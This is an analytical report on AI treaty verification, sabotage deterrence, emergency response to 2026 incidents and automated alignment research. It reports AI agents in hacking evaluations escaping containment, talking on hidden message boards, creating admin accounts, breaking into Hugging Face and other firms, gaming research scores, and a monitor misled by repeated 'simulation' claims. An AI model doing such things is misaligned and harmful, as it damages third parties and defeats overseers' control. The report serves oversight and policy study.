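The people involved may be harder to hide than the buildings. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini, without counting most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. If a secret project needed that many people, any of them could reveal it. Baker and colleagues suggest financial rewards for whistleblowers and regular meetings between employees and inspectors, so that asking for a meeting doesn't arouse suspicion. A determined government could respond by using a small, carefully chosen team and watching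 it closely.

AI would make it easier to assemble a team for a secret project. If AI did most of the research, the project would need far fewer scientists, though it would still need managers and people to maintain the machines. The verification layers that governments could use at short notice would therefore weaken during a takeoff, when governments might have nothing else ready.

### How long the preparation would take

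Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that rules on what data centres compute were not yet verifiable, but would be after five years of serious effort. They thought separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and make enough of them to replace much of the existing stock. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the separate devices, and expect that cheats could defeat them until researchers make substantial progress.

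A five-year programme that began today would finish at the end of 2031. Even a one-year programme would finish in December 2027. The November forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist by then. Slowing companies within each country could provide some of the extra time needed.

The lead time also depends on how much AI work an agreement allows. If every large data centre had to shut down, inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips were off, but if hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models, inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes a plan called Last-minute Wake-up, for governments that act only after AI has done substantial harm. They could allow approved work if verification had advanced far enough by then. Otherwise, they might have to switch the chips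 off completely. Better verification would make a slowdown much less disruptive and probably easier for political leaders to accept.

The paper lists 35 measures that could contribute to a halt. It rates 15 as having no technological obstacles, 12 as needing significant effort and 8 as lacking a working prototype.

| Purpose | Examples with no technological obstacle | Examples without a prototype |
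|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Controlling chip factories | Spotting new factories, confirming that one has closed | Checking that new chips contain agreed controls |
| Controlling the use of compute | Limits on training, controls on whole data centres | Controls inside chips, reliable monitoring software |
| Watching developers | Compulsory reports, outside tests, whistleblowers | AI auditors |
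| Stopping models from spreading | Restricting who can use or download them | Models that nobody can retrain |
| Restricting research | Tracking key researchers, telling models to refuse AI research | None |

A measure with no technological obstacle may still need a law, a budget and trained inspectors. Gathering chips into declared data centres and protecting model weights are both in the middle group, and most plans for a halt depend on these or similar measures.

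A simpler option is to stop making AI chips. The factories are few, large and fragile, so each country could confirm for itself that the other's factories had stopped. Barnett and colleagues think a halt could delay dangerous AI by decades if it began before anyone had made enough chips to build such AI. But a halt wouldn't stop companies from using the chips they already have, and after the past year's growth those may be enough.

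### MIRI's draft treaty

The MIRI draft is the strictest of the detailed proposals. It would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as safety required, possibly decades. Under its main limit, countries would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

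The limit on unmonitored clusters follows from these numbers. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need almost two years to reach 10²⁴. Few people could train a dangerous model that way unnoticed, at least with 2025 algorithms.

Better algorithms would undermine the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years the factor is 27, so the same sixteen chips could do in under four weeks work that would once have taken two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone may have been worth about two years of ordinary progress.

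The draft therefore bans research that would lead to more capable general AI or make cheating easier. Scher and colleagues admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. They think this one could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. Interviews might work for well-known scientists, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few people testing ideas on ordinary computers, or an AI system doing it for them.

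The United States and China would control the treaty through a council in which each had a veto. A technical body could tighten the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. So the treaty and its inspectors would have to exist before a takeoff, but the limits could change during one.

A country could leave the agreement after giving 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first. A government leaving in order to race would have little reason to comply. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues left stronger deterrents out of the draft, but they mention that worried countries could add switches that let each side permanently disable the other's chips. These would make withdrawal much less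 attractive, but they would also let an enemy or a hacker destroy a country's AI industry.

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They suggest starting with hotlines, research on verification and limited declarations about chips, then adding advance notice of large training runs and finally binding limits. Arms control treaties have often developed in such stages, but a fast takeoff might leave no time for the later ones.

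### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, uses verification to control the speed of AI development without stopping it permanently. The group recommends the scenario rather than predicting it, but calls it "plausible enough to aim for". In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who contributed to the text, describes the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026). In the late 2020s, alarming advances convince the US president that America has lost control of the situation, and the president proposes joint regulation to China. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move the chips into licensed data centres where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

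In the early 2030s the two governments let AI become more capable again, up to a limit they raise together. Companies still train the models and sell access to them. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the limit at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Large numbers of AIs at that level work on alignment inside data centres built to contain them. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, and an intelligence explosion follows.

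The plan depends on bringing nearly all AI compute under inspection. Alexander says governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, puts the plan's target at about 99% of the world's AI compute. This is plausible because most chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces.

The remaining 1.5% could still be dangerous. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. Chan and colleagues estimate that 1.5% of OpenAI's compute could run the equivalent of 300,000 expert researchers. But the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than ten years to produce an intelligence explosion. This may be partly because so many automated researchers would have very little compute left for experiments.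 If small experiments were enough, the project could move much faster.

The plan assumes that the agreement will eventually fail, so it moves as quickly as seems safe. The nuclear agreements between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but the last one expired in 2026. The agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make hidden projects easier, until a few scattered computers were enough to run one. A treaty that only postponed superintelligence might end with no more knowledge of how to build it safely, so the plan uses the extra years for alignment research.

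The scenario's timetable looks optimistic. It assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a slowdown, but its authors have since moved their forecasts earlier. If the monitoring equipment takes two years and governments start only after an alarming event, AI could pass the planned limit before anyone can enforce it.

### Trust, human judgement and better algorithms

Alexander calls the agreement "trustless", meaning it should work even if each side tries as hard as it can to cheat. Friedman replies that each side would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the first declarations of how many chips exist. People would also have to decide what counts as forbidden work, how much evidence proves a violation and who settles disputes. Harack and colleagues leave open whether automatic checks would be enough or human judges would have to handle unclear cases.

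The time human judgement takes would be a particular problem in a fast takeoff. Suppose a power meter shows 10% more activity than a country declared. The cause could be a faulty meter, an inefficient program or a secret training run. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation, then investigating, and finally demanding a temporary shutdown. If each step took a month, a cheating country would gain three months. Governments could agree beforehand on deadlines and on what happens when a country doesn't answer, leaving only the judgement about the particular case for later.

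The other main criticism is that counting chips won't help if somebody discovers how to build dangerous AI with very few of them. One critic on the forum LessWrong argued that researchers would probably find such an algorithm and publish it. The critic thought the plan made this worse by requiring companies to publish their ideas, and wanted secrecy rules like those for nuclear weapons.

Defenders of the plan replied that it does try to slow algorithmic progress, and one estimated that about 90% of this progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, limiting compute would slow most of it. Secrecy would also create a new danger, because if only the two governments knew about a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other being able to tell. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* argues that if research were published, people could learn which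 developments are dangerous and stop pursuing them.

The 90% estimate is a guess from an online discussion, and the remaining 10% could include the discovery that matters most. Chip-based verification therefore suits a slowdown of several years better than a permanent ban. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could prevent violations indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give people time to understand the newest AI and prepare defences before it spreads.

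### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

Friedman's deeper objection is that monitoring can show whether a country is keeping an agreement but can't give it a reason to comply. A new leader or a sudden technical lead could change a government's mind even if every inspection went well.

Neither government has shown much desire for a slowdown. President Trump rejected one in September 2026 on the grounds that China would catch up. That is a strong objection to slowing down alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that would let American inspectors check that China had slowed down too. US agencies also accused Chinese companies of distillation that month, which is unlikely to have made either side more willing to open its data centres to inspectors.

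According to Baker and colleagues, the Chinese government retreated from stricter AI safety proposals in 2023 and 2024, amid discussion that failing to develop was "the greatest threat to security". American legislators backed away from regulation at around the same time, often because they feared losing to China. Each country used the race as a reason not to slow down. If each could check what the other was doing, part of that reason would disappear.

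The AI Futures Project thinks China might accept an offer because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. By the same logic, the United States would be giving up a lead, as Scher and colleagues admit about their own treaty. An American president would have to believe that the danger of the race outweighed the advantage of winning it. The two countries did agree in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, but that promise was much easier to make because neither side had to give up anything it wanted.

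Governments can work on verification without settling this disagreement. Researching monitoring devices and keeping records of chip sales would both be useful if a crisis changed a leader's mind about a slowdown, and neither would slow American companies today. A government might still refuse inspections of its data centres for fear of revealing where they are or what they do.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

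*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which needs much less cooperation. Each country would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to producing destabilising AI. The threat would discourage countries from trying, much as the fear of nuclear retaliation discourages a first strike. The strategy also includes export controls on chips and better security for models and algorithms, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue groups.

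Under this arrangement, no country would have to admit inspectors or sign a treaty. But each would still have to know where its rival's main projects were and how far they had advanced, because a threat can't stop a project that nobody has found. Finding this out would require much of the same intelligence work as verification, without the help of whistleblower programmes or declared data centres.

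Governments would have to prepare attacks in advance, since spies can take years to get into a well-protected network. They would also need to make clear which activities would provoke an attack. If these limits were vague, one country might cross them by accident, or the other might attack a harmless project. A fast takeoff makes clear limits harder to set, because AI might go from useful to decisive within months. A government that feared acting too late would have a reason to strike early, on weak evidence.

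Security good enough to keep the best foreign spies out of a data centre can also prevent them from sabotaging it, which might leave missiles as the only credible threat. A missile attack could start a war between nuclear powers. It could also kill many civilians if the data centre is in a city, and companies are choosing where to build data centres now.

Sabotage might delay a rival by months, but neither side would know from it when the danger had passed. The two governments would still need to agree on what AI development was acceptable and find a way to verify compliance. The MIRI draft puts inspections first and keeps the threat of force as a last resort. Gathering chips into a few declared places would make them easier to monitor and, if necessary, to disable.

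## Emergency response and the AI break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in a closed environment with some safeguards turned off, and the agents left that environment, without being told to, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented. Responders had to improvise much of their work, so the case is a good test of how much a company or government can leave until an emergency begins.

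Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories.

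### Who noticed, and when

The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw some of this at around the same time. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents probing OpenAI's research network. On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that it didn't need to stop. |
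| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. Responders found that agents had taken control of it, and they shut it down and rebuilt it. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarted the evaluations, and agents reached the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, whose own monitoring detected the intrusion. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was behind it. |
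| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. The two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its models' role. |

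It took nine days from the first intrusion to work out who was responsible. Neither company could easily have done it alone. Hugging Face had the traces of an unknown attacker, and OpenAI had a strange collection of credentials. Once the companies compared the two, they matched them within a day. If AI research moved ten times faster than it does today, nine days would bring about as much progress as three months do now.

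OpenAI staff had seen warning signs on three occasions before the break-in, so detection wasn't the company's main failure. In early July they treated the problem as an ordinary security flaw, fixed it, and resumed work. But the model had been in training while the first message board existed, and within about a day of the restart its agents found another way to leave messages for one another. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't yet understood that the agents were communicating.

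### What OpenAI had, and what it added

OpenAI already had a closed test environment, controls on outgoing traffic, monitoring of its infrastructure and a plan for AI safety incidents. It also had safeguards for its commercial products, but it left them out of these tests because they would have hidden how capable the models were. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had mainly applied them to agents that write code for its staff, not to research runs.

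After the incident, OpenAI extended these monitors to training and evaluation. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also specifying who may stop an experiment, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though it is easier to catch an attack one has already studied. The 30-minute rule is probably the more important change, because on 27 June an alert reached people who decided the evaluation could go on. Under the new rule, they would have to justify continuing, rather than stopping. The rule will work only if severe alerts are fairly rare. If monitors interrupt valuable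 training runs several times a day, staff will be under pressure to call the alerts false.

Stopping the agents was slow even after OpenAI knew what had happened. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI thought it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. A month later it was still developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company. If a government had ordered the models shut down on 20 July, it would have had to wait while OpenAI searched for them.

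Checking beforehand that every task in the evaluation could be solved might have prevented much of the trouble. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task in the intended way were more likely to look for another way. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task can be solved before they use it.

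None of these additions would have taken years. OpenAI could have adopted most of them between late May and July if it had recognised the warning and known how to respond.

### A defender locked out of its tools

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts. It then had to understand more than 17,000 recorded actions. Fortune (2026) reported that most of them had failed, so investigators had to pick out the few that mattered. AI agents helped them do this in hours instead of days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

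The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from a person planning one. Investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with freely available weights. They could run it on their own machines, which also kept stolen passwords from leaving the company.

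Hugging Face advises others to test such a model and have it ready before an incident. This is easy to prepare, but it only works if an open model is good enough, and open models trail the frontier by months. In a fast takeoff, a defender might face an attacker far more capable than any model it could download. AI companies could address this by vetting responders in advance and giving them access that the usual safeguards don't block. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme only after the attack.

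### What old records revealed

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past evaluation runs. By 24 July, staff had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and neither of the first two it reached had noticed anything.

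The evaluator Irregular ran the tests on machines that had internet access because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic, although the models had been told they had none. Unlike OpenAI's models, these hadn't escaped from a closed environment. In the most serious case, a model obtained several hundred rows of a real company's data.

Anthropic first used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but it missed some. Staff discovered this in August while collecting material for METR, and the missing transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person who spent five minutes on each transcript would have needed about 400 working years to review them. AI can make this kind of investigation almost a real-time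 measure if somebody kept the records.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. The early disclosure was still worthwhile because it let the victims start repairs. But anyone who had based new rules on the July explanation would have had to revise them within weeks.

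Records could show what had happened but couldn't prevent it. In one test, a model published harmful software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A monitor that could block the model's actions might have stopped this, while a review weeks later could only help with the clean-up. Anthropic admits it monitored some high-risk tests live but checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards for most. By the end of August it had built and installed a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a monitor is quick to build but protects only tests run after it is installed.

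Monitoring also has to be hard to fool. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, the ones that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the harmful software case. The model had written many times that its environment was simulated, and this repetition led the monitor to accept the claim.

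### Meta, Google and the value of telling others

On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service during testing. Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the same problem Anthropic had reported the week before, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

Google took longer to go public. Its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, again in tests run by Irregular. The fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model had internet access by mistake. Irregular says it notified the affected AI companies in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. It spoke publicly only when journalists asked, according to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies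 in May test*.

Google argued that the intrusions did no damage and resembled the work of hackers whom companies reward for finding flaws. It did contact the affected companies, and the model stopped each time it recognised that a system was real. This is a reasonable case for treating the incident as minor, but a weak one for keeping quiet about it. Anthropic started its search because OpenAI had published. If OpenAI had waited as long as Google did, Anthropic might not have looked until September, and its victims would not have known until then.

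The same evaluator's mistakes affected Anthropic, Meta and Google. AI companies share many suppliers, so an incident at one is often a warning for the rest. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. METR (2026) also checked its evaluations, and an initial scan found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone.

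Companies led the response throughout, deciding which models to stop and when to restart them. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive two days after its disclosure to question how the company contained its models and detected unusual behaviour. Leaving the decisions about models to companies was tolerable because they wanted to cooperate and the damage was limited. A government would need its own plans for a company that refused to cooperate, or for an AI system that its developer could no longer stop.

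### What an emergency plan contains

In a 2024 paper on American preparedness, Wasil and colleagues considered three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign state stealing a model's weights, and people getting past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (November 2025) starts from the four phases China uses to handle any emergency (prevention, warning, response and recovery). It proposes that developers test for dangerous capabilities before release and agree beforehand what they will do at each level of danger.

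A usable plan needs a way to detect the emergency, a threshold for acting, named people who are responsible, the legal authority to act, contact lines and regular drills. Having only some of these wasn't enough for OpenAI. It could detect the emergency and, as the owner of the models, had full authority to stop them, but it had no threshold that would have forced a halt on 27 June. Security staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in contact about a different question on 17 July, but didn't compare the right evidence until three days later. A drill might have revealed beforehand that OpenAI couldn't quickly find every running copy of a model.

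Each of the four main jurisdictions has some power it could use in such an emergency, but these powers don't fit the July incident well.

| Jurisdiction | A power it could use | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The president can block transactions after declaring an economic emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| European Union | The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and fine it for refusing | The power concerns models on the European market |
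| United Kingdom | Ministers can make temporary emergency regulations, which may ban activities or seize property | They can't reach a data centre in another country |
| China | Authorities can restrict network traffic in an area during a major security incident | Cutting the connection doesn't stop the model |

The European power is the only one of these written for AI models, but the model that did most of the hacking in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The British power, under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, is much broader, but regulations made under it lapse within days unless Parliament approves them. Ministers didn't use it even during Covid-19, so officials would be trying it for the first time in a crisis they barely understood. China added AI to its national emergency plan in 2025, so its officials at least have an established framework.

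The AI Futures Project may be right that the US government could order a simple halt with little preparation, but a company could challenge the order in court, and a fast-moving incident might be over before a judge ruled. The duty to report emergencies also has gaps. California's SB 53 covers a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in that hurts nobody, such as the one at Hugging Face, may not have to be reported.

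A law that let officials order a particular model or data centre shut down would take months or years to pass, so it has to be passed before a fast takeoff. Officials could still decide later whether to use it. To make the power harder to abuse, legislators could require a senior official to sign each order, make each order expire after a week or two, and let the company appeal while it obeyed.

### Do plans survive an emergency?

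A common objection is that real emergencies never follow the plan, and the events of July support it. OpenAI concedes that the agents' behaviour didn't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Hugging Face hadn't expected its best analytical tools to refuse to work. A detailed scenario written in 2025 would probably have involved a single runaway model or a human attacker, not hundreds of agents leaving one another notes.

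Improvisation also achieved a lot. Within three days of reading about OpenAI's incident, Anthropic had found three of its own. But it could do so because it had stored the transcripts and someone had the authority to stop every hacking evaluation the same day. In July, planning failed mostly where it tried to predict the emergency. The parts of a plan that would have helped, such as a rule for when to stop and a person with the authority to apply it, don't depend on predicting the emergency correctly.

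For comparison, malicious software called WannaCry spread through computers around the world in May 2017 and disrupted hospitals in England. The UK's National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan assigning responsibilities but hadn't tested it with local organisations. When the attack came, it wasn't immediately clear who should lead, and many hospitals couldn't email national bodies because their systems were infected or switched off. The attack slowed mainly because a security researcher outside the health service improvised a way to deactivate the software. But a rehearsal would almost certainly have shown that hospitals needed another way to communicate.

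In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held its first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. It later published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. The playbook helps with lines of contact, which were a weakness in July, but sharing is voluntary and the playbook gives nobody the power to stop a model.

Tabletop discussion also can't establish whether a shutdown works. To test that, a company would have to pick a model without warning its staff, order every copy stopped and measure how long it took. OpenAI needed nine days from 20 July to find the last version. A company can repeat the exercise until the shutdown takes only minutes, and it would lose only some computing time.

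## Alignment research done before and during takeoff

Even a company that can stop every copy of a misbehaving model within minutes needs to learn how to build a model that behaves well. Nobody yet knows how to do that for AI much more capable than people, and companies expect to hand much of the research to AI. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes how a team at OpenAI set out in 2023 to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team has since collapsed, but Jan Leike, who co-led it, now leads alignment research at Anthropic and still thinks the approach can work.

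*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the plan step by step. Developers first build an AI system that can do practical alignment work, such as writing code, running experiments and looking for ways to make a model misbehave. Once they are satisfied that it isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own, many copies of it work with human researchers to align the next model and estimate the chance that this new model is scheming. If that chance is low enough, the new model joins the research and helps align its successor. People do less of the work each time, and hand over the main responsibility once AI does all of it better than they do.

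If the plan works, alignment research speeds up along with everything else. *What's the short timeline plan?* describes a scenario in which the first such system does 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than a year.

### The first AI researcher has to be trustworthy

Developers plan to have AI solve alignment because they can't do it themselves, but they have to align the first AI system that does this research without its help. If that system is scheming, it could sabotage the research, hold back its best ideas or pass its goals on to its successors.

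In the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a 2025 essay by the safety researcher Joshua Clymer, Yudkowsky objected that even an AI with no hidden goal might be useless for alignment research. If people can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones, they will reward an AI for the arguments they like. Yudkowsky imagined a foundation that wants an AI to point out mistakes in the foundation's forecasts, but whose judges always give the prize to a reassuring essay. An AI trained on the judges' decisions would learn to reassure them rather than point out mistakes.

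The usual reply is that the first AI researcher needs to be trustworthy only at a limited task. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sets the target at an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and it may be much easier. People who couldn't align a superintelligence unaided might still build an AI researcher that helps them do it, and they could keep supervising its work. Clymer adds that the AI could learn how careful people change their minds when they see new evidence, without having to copy their present opinions about alignment, and then do that for much longer than any person could.

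Alignment research may not be a limited enough task for an AI to do safely, though. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could train an AI to do his own job without its becoming dangerous. Carlsmith expects at least some period when AI can do expert alignment research but hasn't yet escaped control. One reason is that an AI that took over would eventually have to align its own successors, so it would need the same skill. Their disagreement is largely about whether AI becomes useful for this research before it becomes dangerous, and how long before. If the gap is only a few weeks, developers will have to recognise it at once and already have the research planned.

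Developers might also get useful research from an AI they don't trust, provided they can check all of its work. Carlsmith finds this option frightening. Reviewers can tolerate missing a few honest mistakes, but a scheming AI would deliberately put errors where they don't look.

### What nine copies of Claude achieved

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026) reports a direct test of part of the plan. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of how a weak model can train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI more capable than themselves.

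The teacher had about half a billion weights and the student about four billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. It learned from the teacher's judgements, many of which were wrong, and never saw the correct ones. The score was

(s − w) / (c − w)

where s is the student's accuracy, w the teacher's accuracy, and c the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct judgements. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm. To take invented numbers, if w is 60% and c is 80%, a score of 0.23 corresponds to an accuracy of 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 to 79.4%.

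Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Claude agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, their best method scored 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage. At eight hours a day, two people work 112 hours in seven days, about a seventh of the agents' total. These two were also adjusting existing methods rather than inventing new ones. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so part of their gain may have come from fitting the test. Still, the gap is very large, and a company could run thousands of agents instead of nine.

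The method worked less well elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, though the coding score was still double the human result. The agents' second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic says this was the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may never have been tried on a commercial model. Wen and colleagues suspect that their set-up caused the failure. They may be right, but the study gives no evidence that the agents' ideas would make a real product safer.

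The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge to see which worked. Some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct answer from the change in score. The researchers had worked hard to prevent cheating but hadn't predicted any of these tricks. They caught the tricks because people could still understand what the agents had done.

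### A larger success and two rejected papers

In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known problems, such as deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each team tried to train one problem out of a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training, and the agents built on whatever raised the model's score across several tests. For all ten problems, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one test to optimise, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

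Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

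In a trial closer to the plan itself, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one raised the model's safety score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is encouraging evidence that one model can help align a stronger one, but the difference in capability was tiny. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on a general capability index, and Opus 4.8 scored 158. The early version had also already had some alignment training, and the tests covered only failures that people had identified beforehand.

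Two of the three authors had worked on the April study, so this isn't an independent replication. An independent group got a much worse result on a different kind of task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on AI use. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

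The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had tested their ideas on very small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out problems with the design, the agents mostly added caveats. They also finished early, with more than half the money unspent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when it tried one of the two questions.

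Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Still, the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did poor research in this experiment, where it had to judge for itself what would count as progress, after beating experienced researchers in the August study, which used a test to score results. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

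### Research that nobody can score

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Some aims to improve a number, as in the studies by Wen and Chen. Some is ordinary science, which people check with experiments or mathematics. The rest is conceptual work that people can check only by thinking about it, such as deciding whether a test on today's models is evidence about much more capable ones. People have a good record of evaluating science but a poor record of settling philosophical disputes.

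Carlsmith would therefore first automate the research that is easy to check, and use much of it to find better ways of judging the rest. For instance, researchers could train an AI on easy physics problems and test it on medium ones. If the skill carries over, they have some reason to trust its answers to hard problems they can't check. This test doesn't work on a scheming AI, which might answer honestly only when it expects somebody to check.

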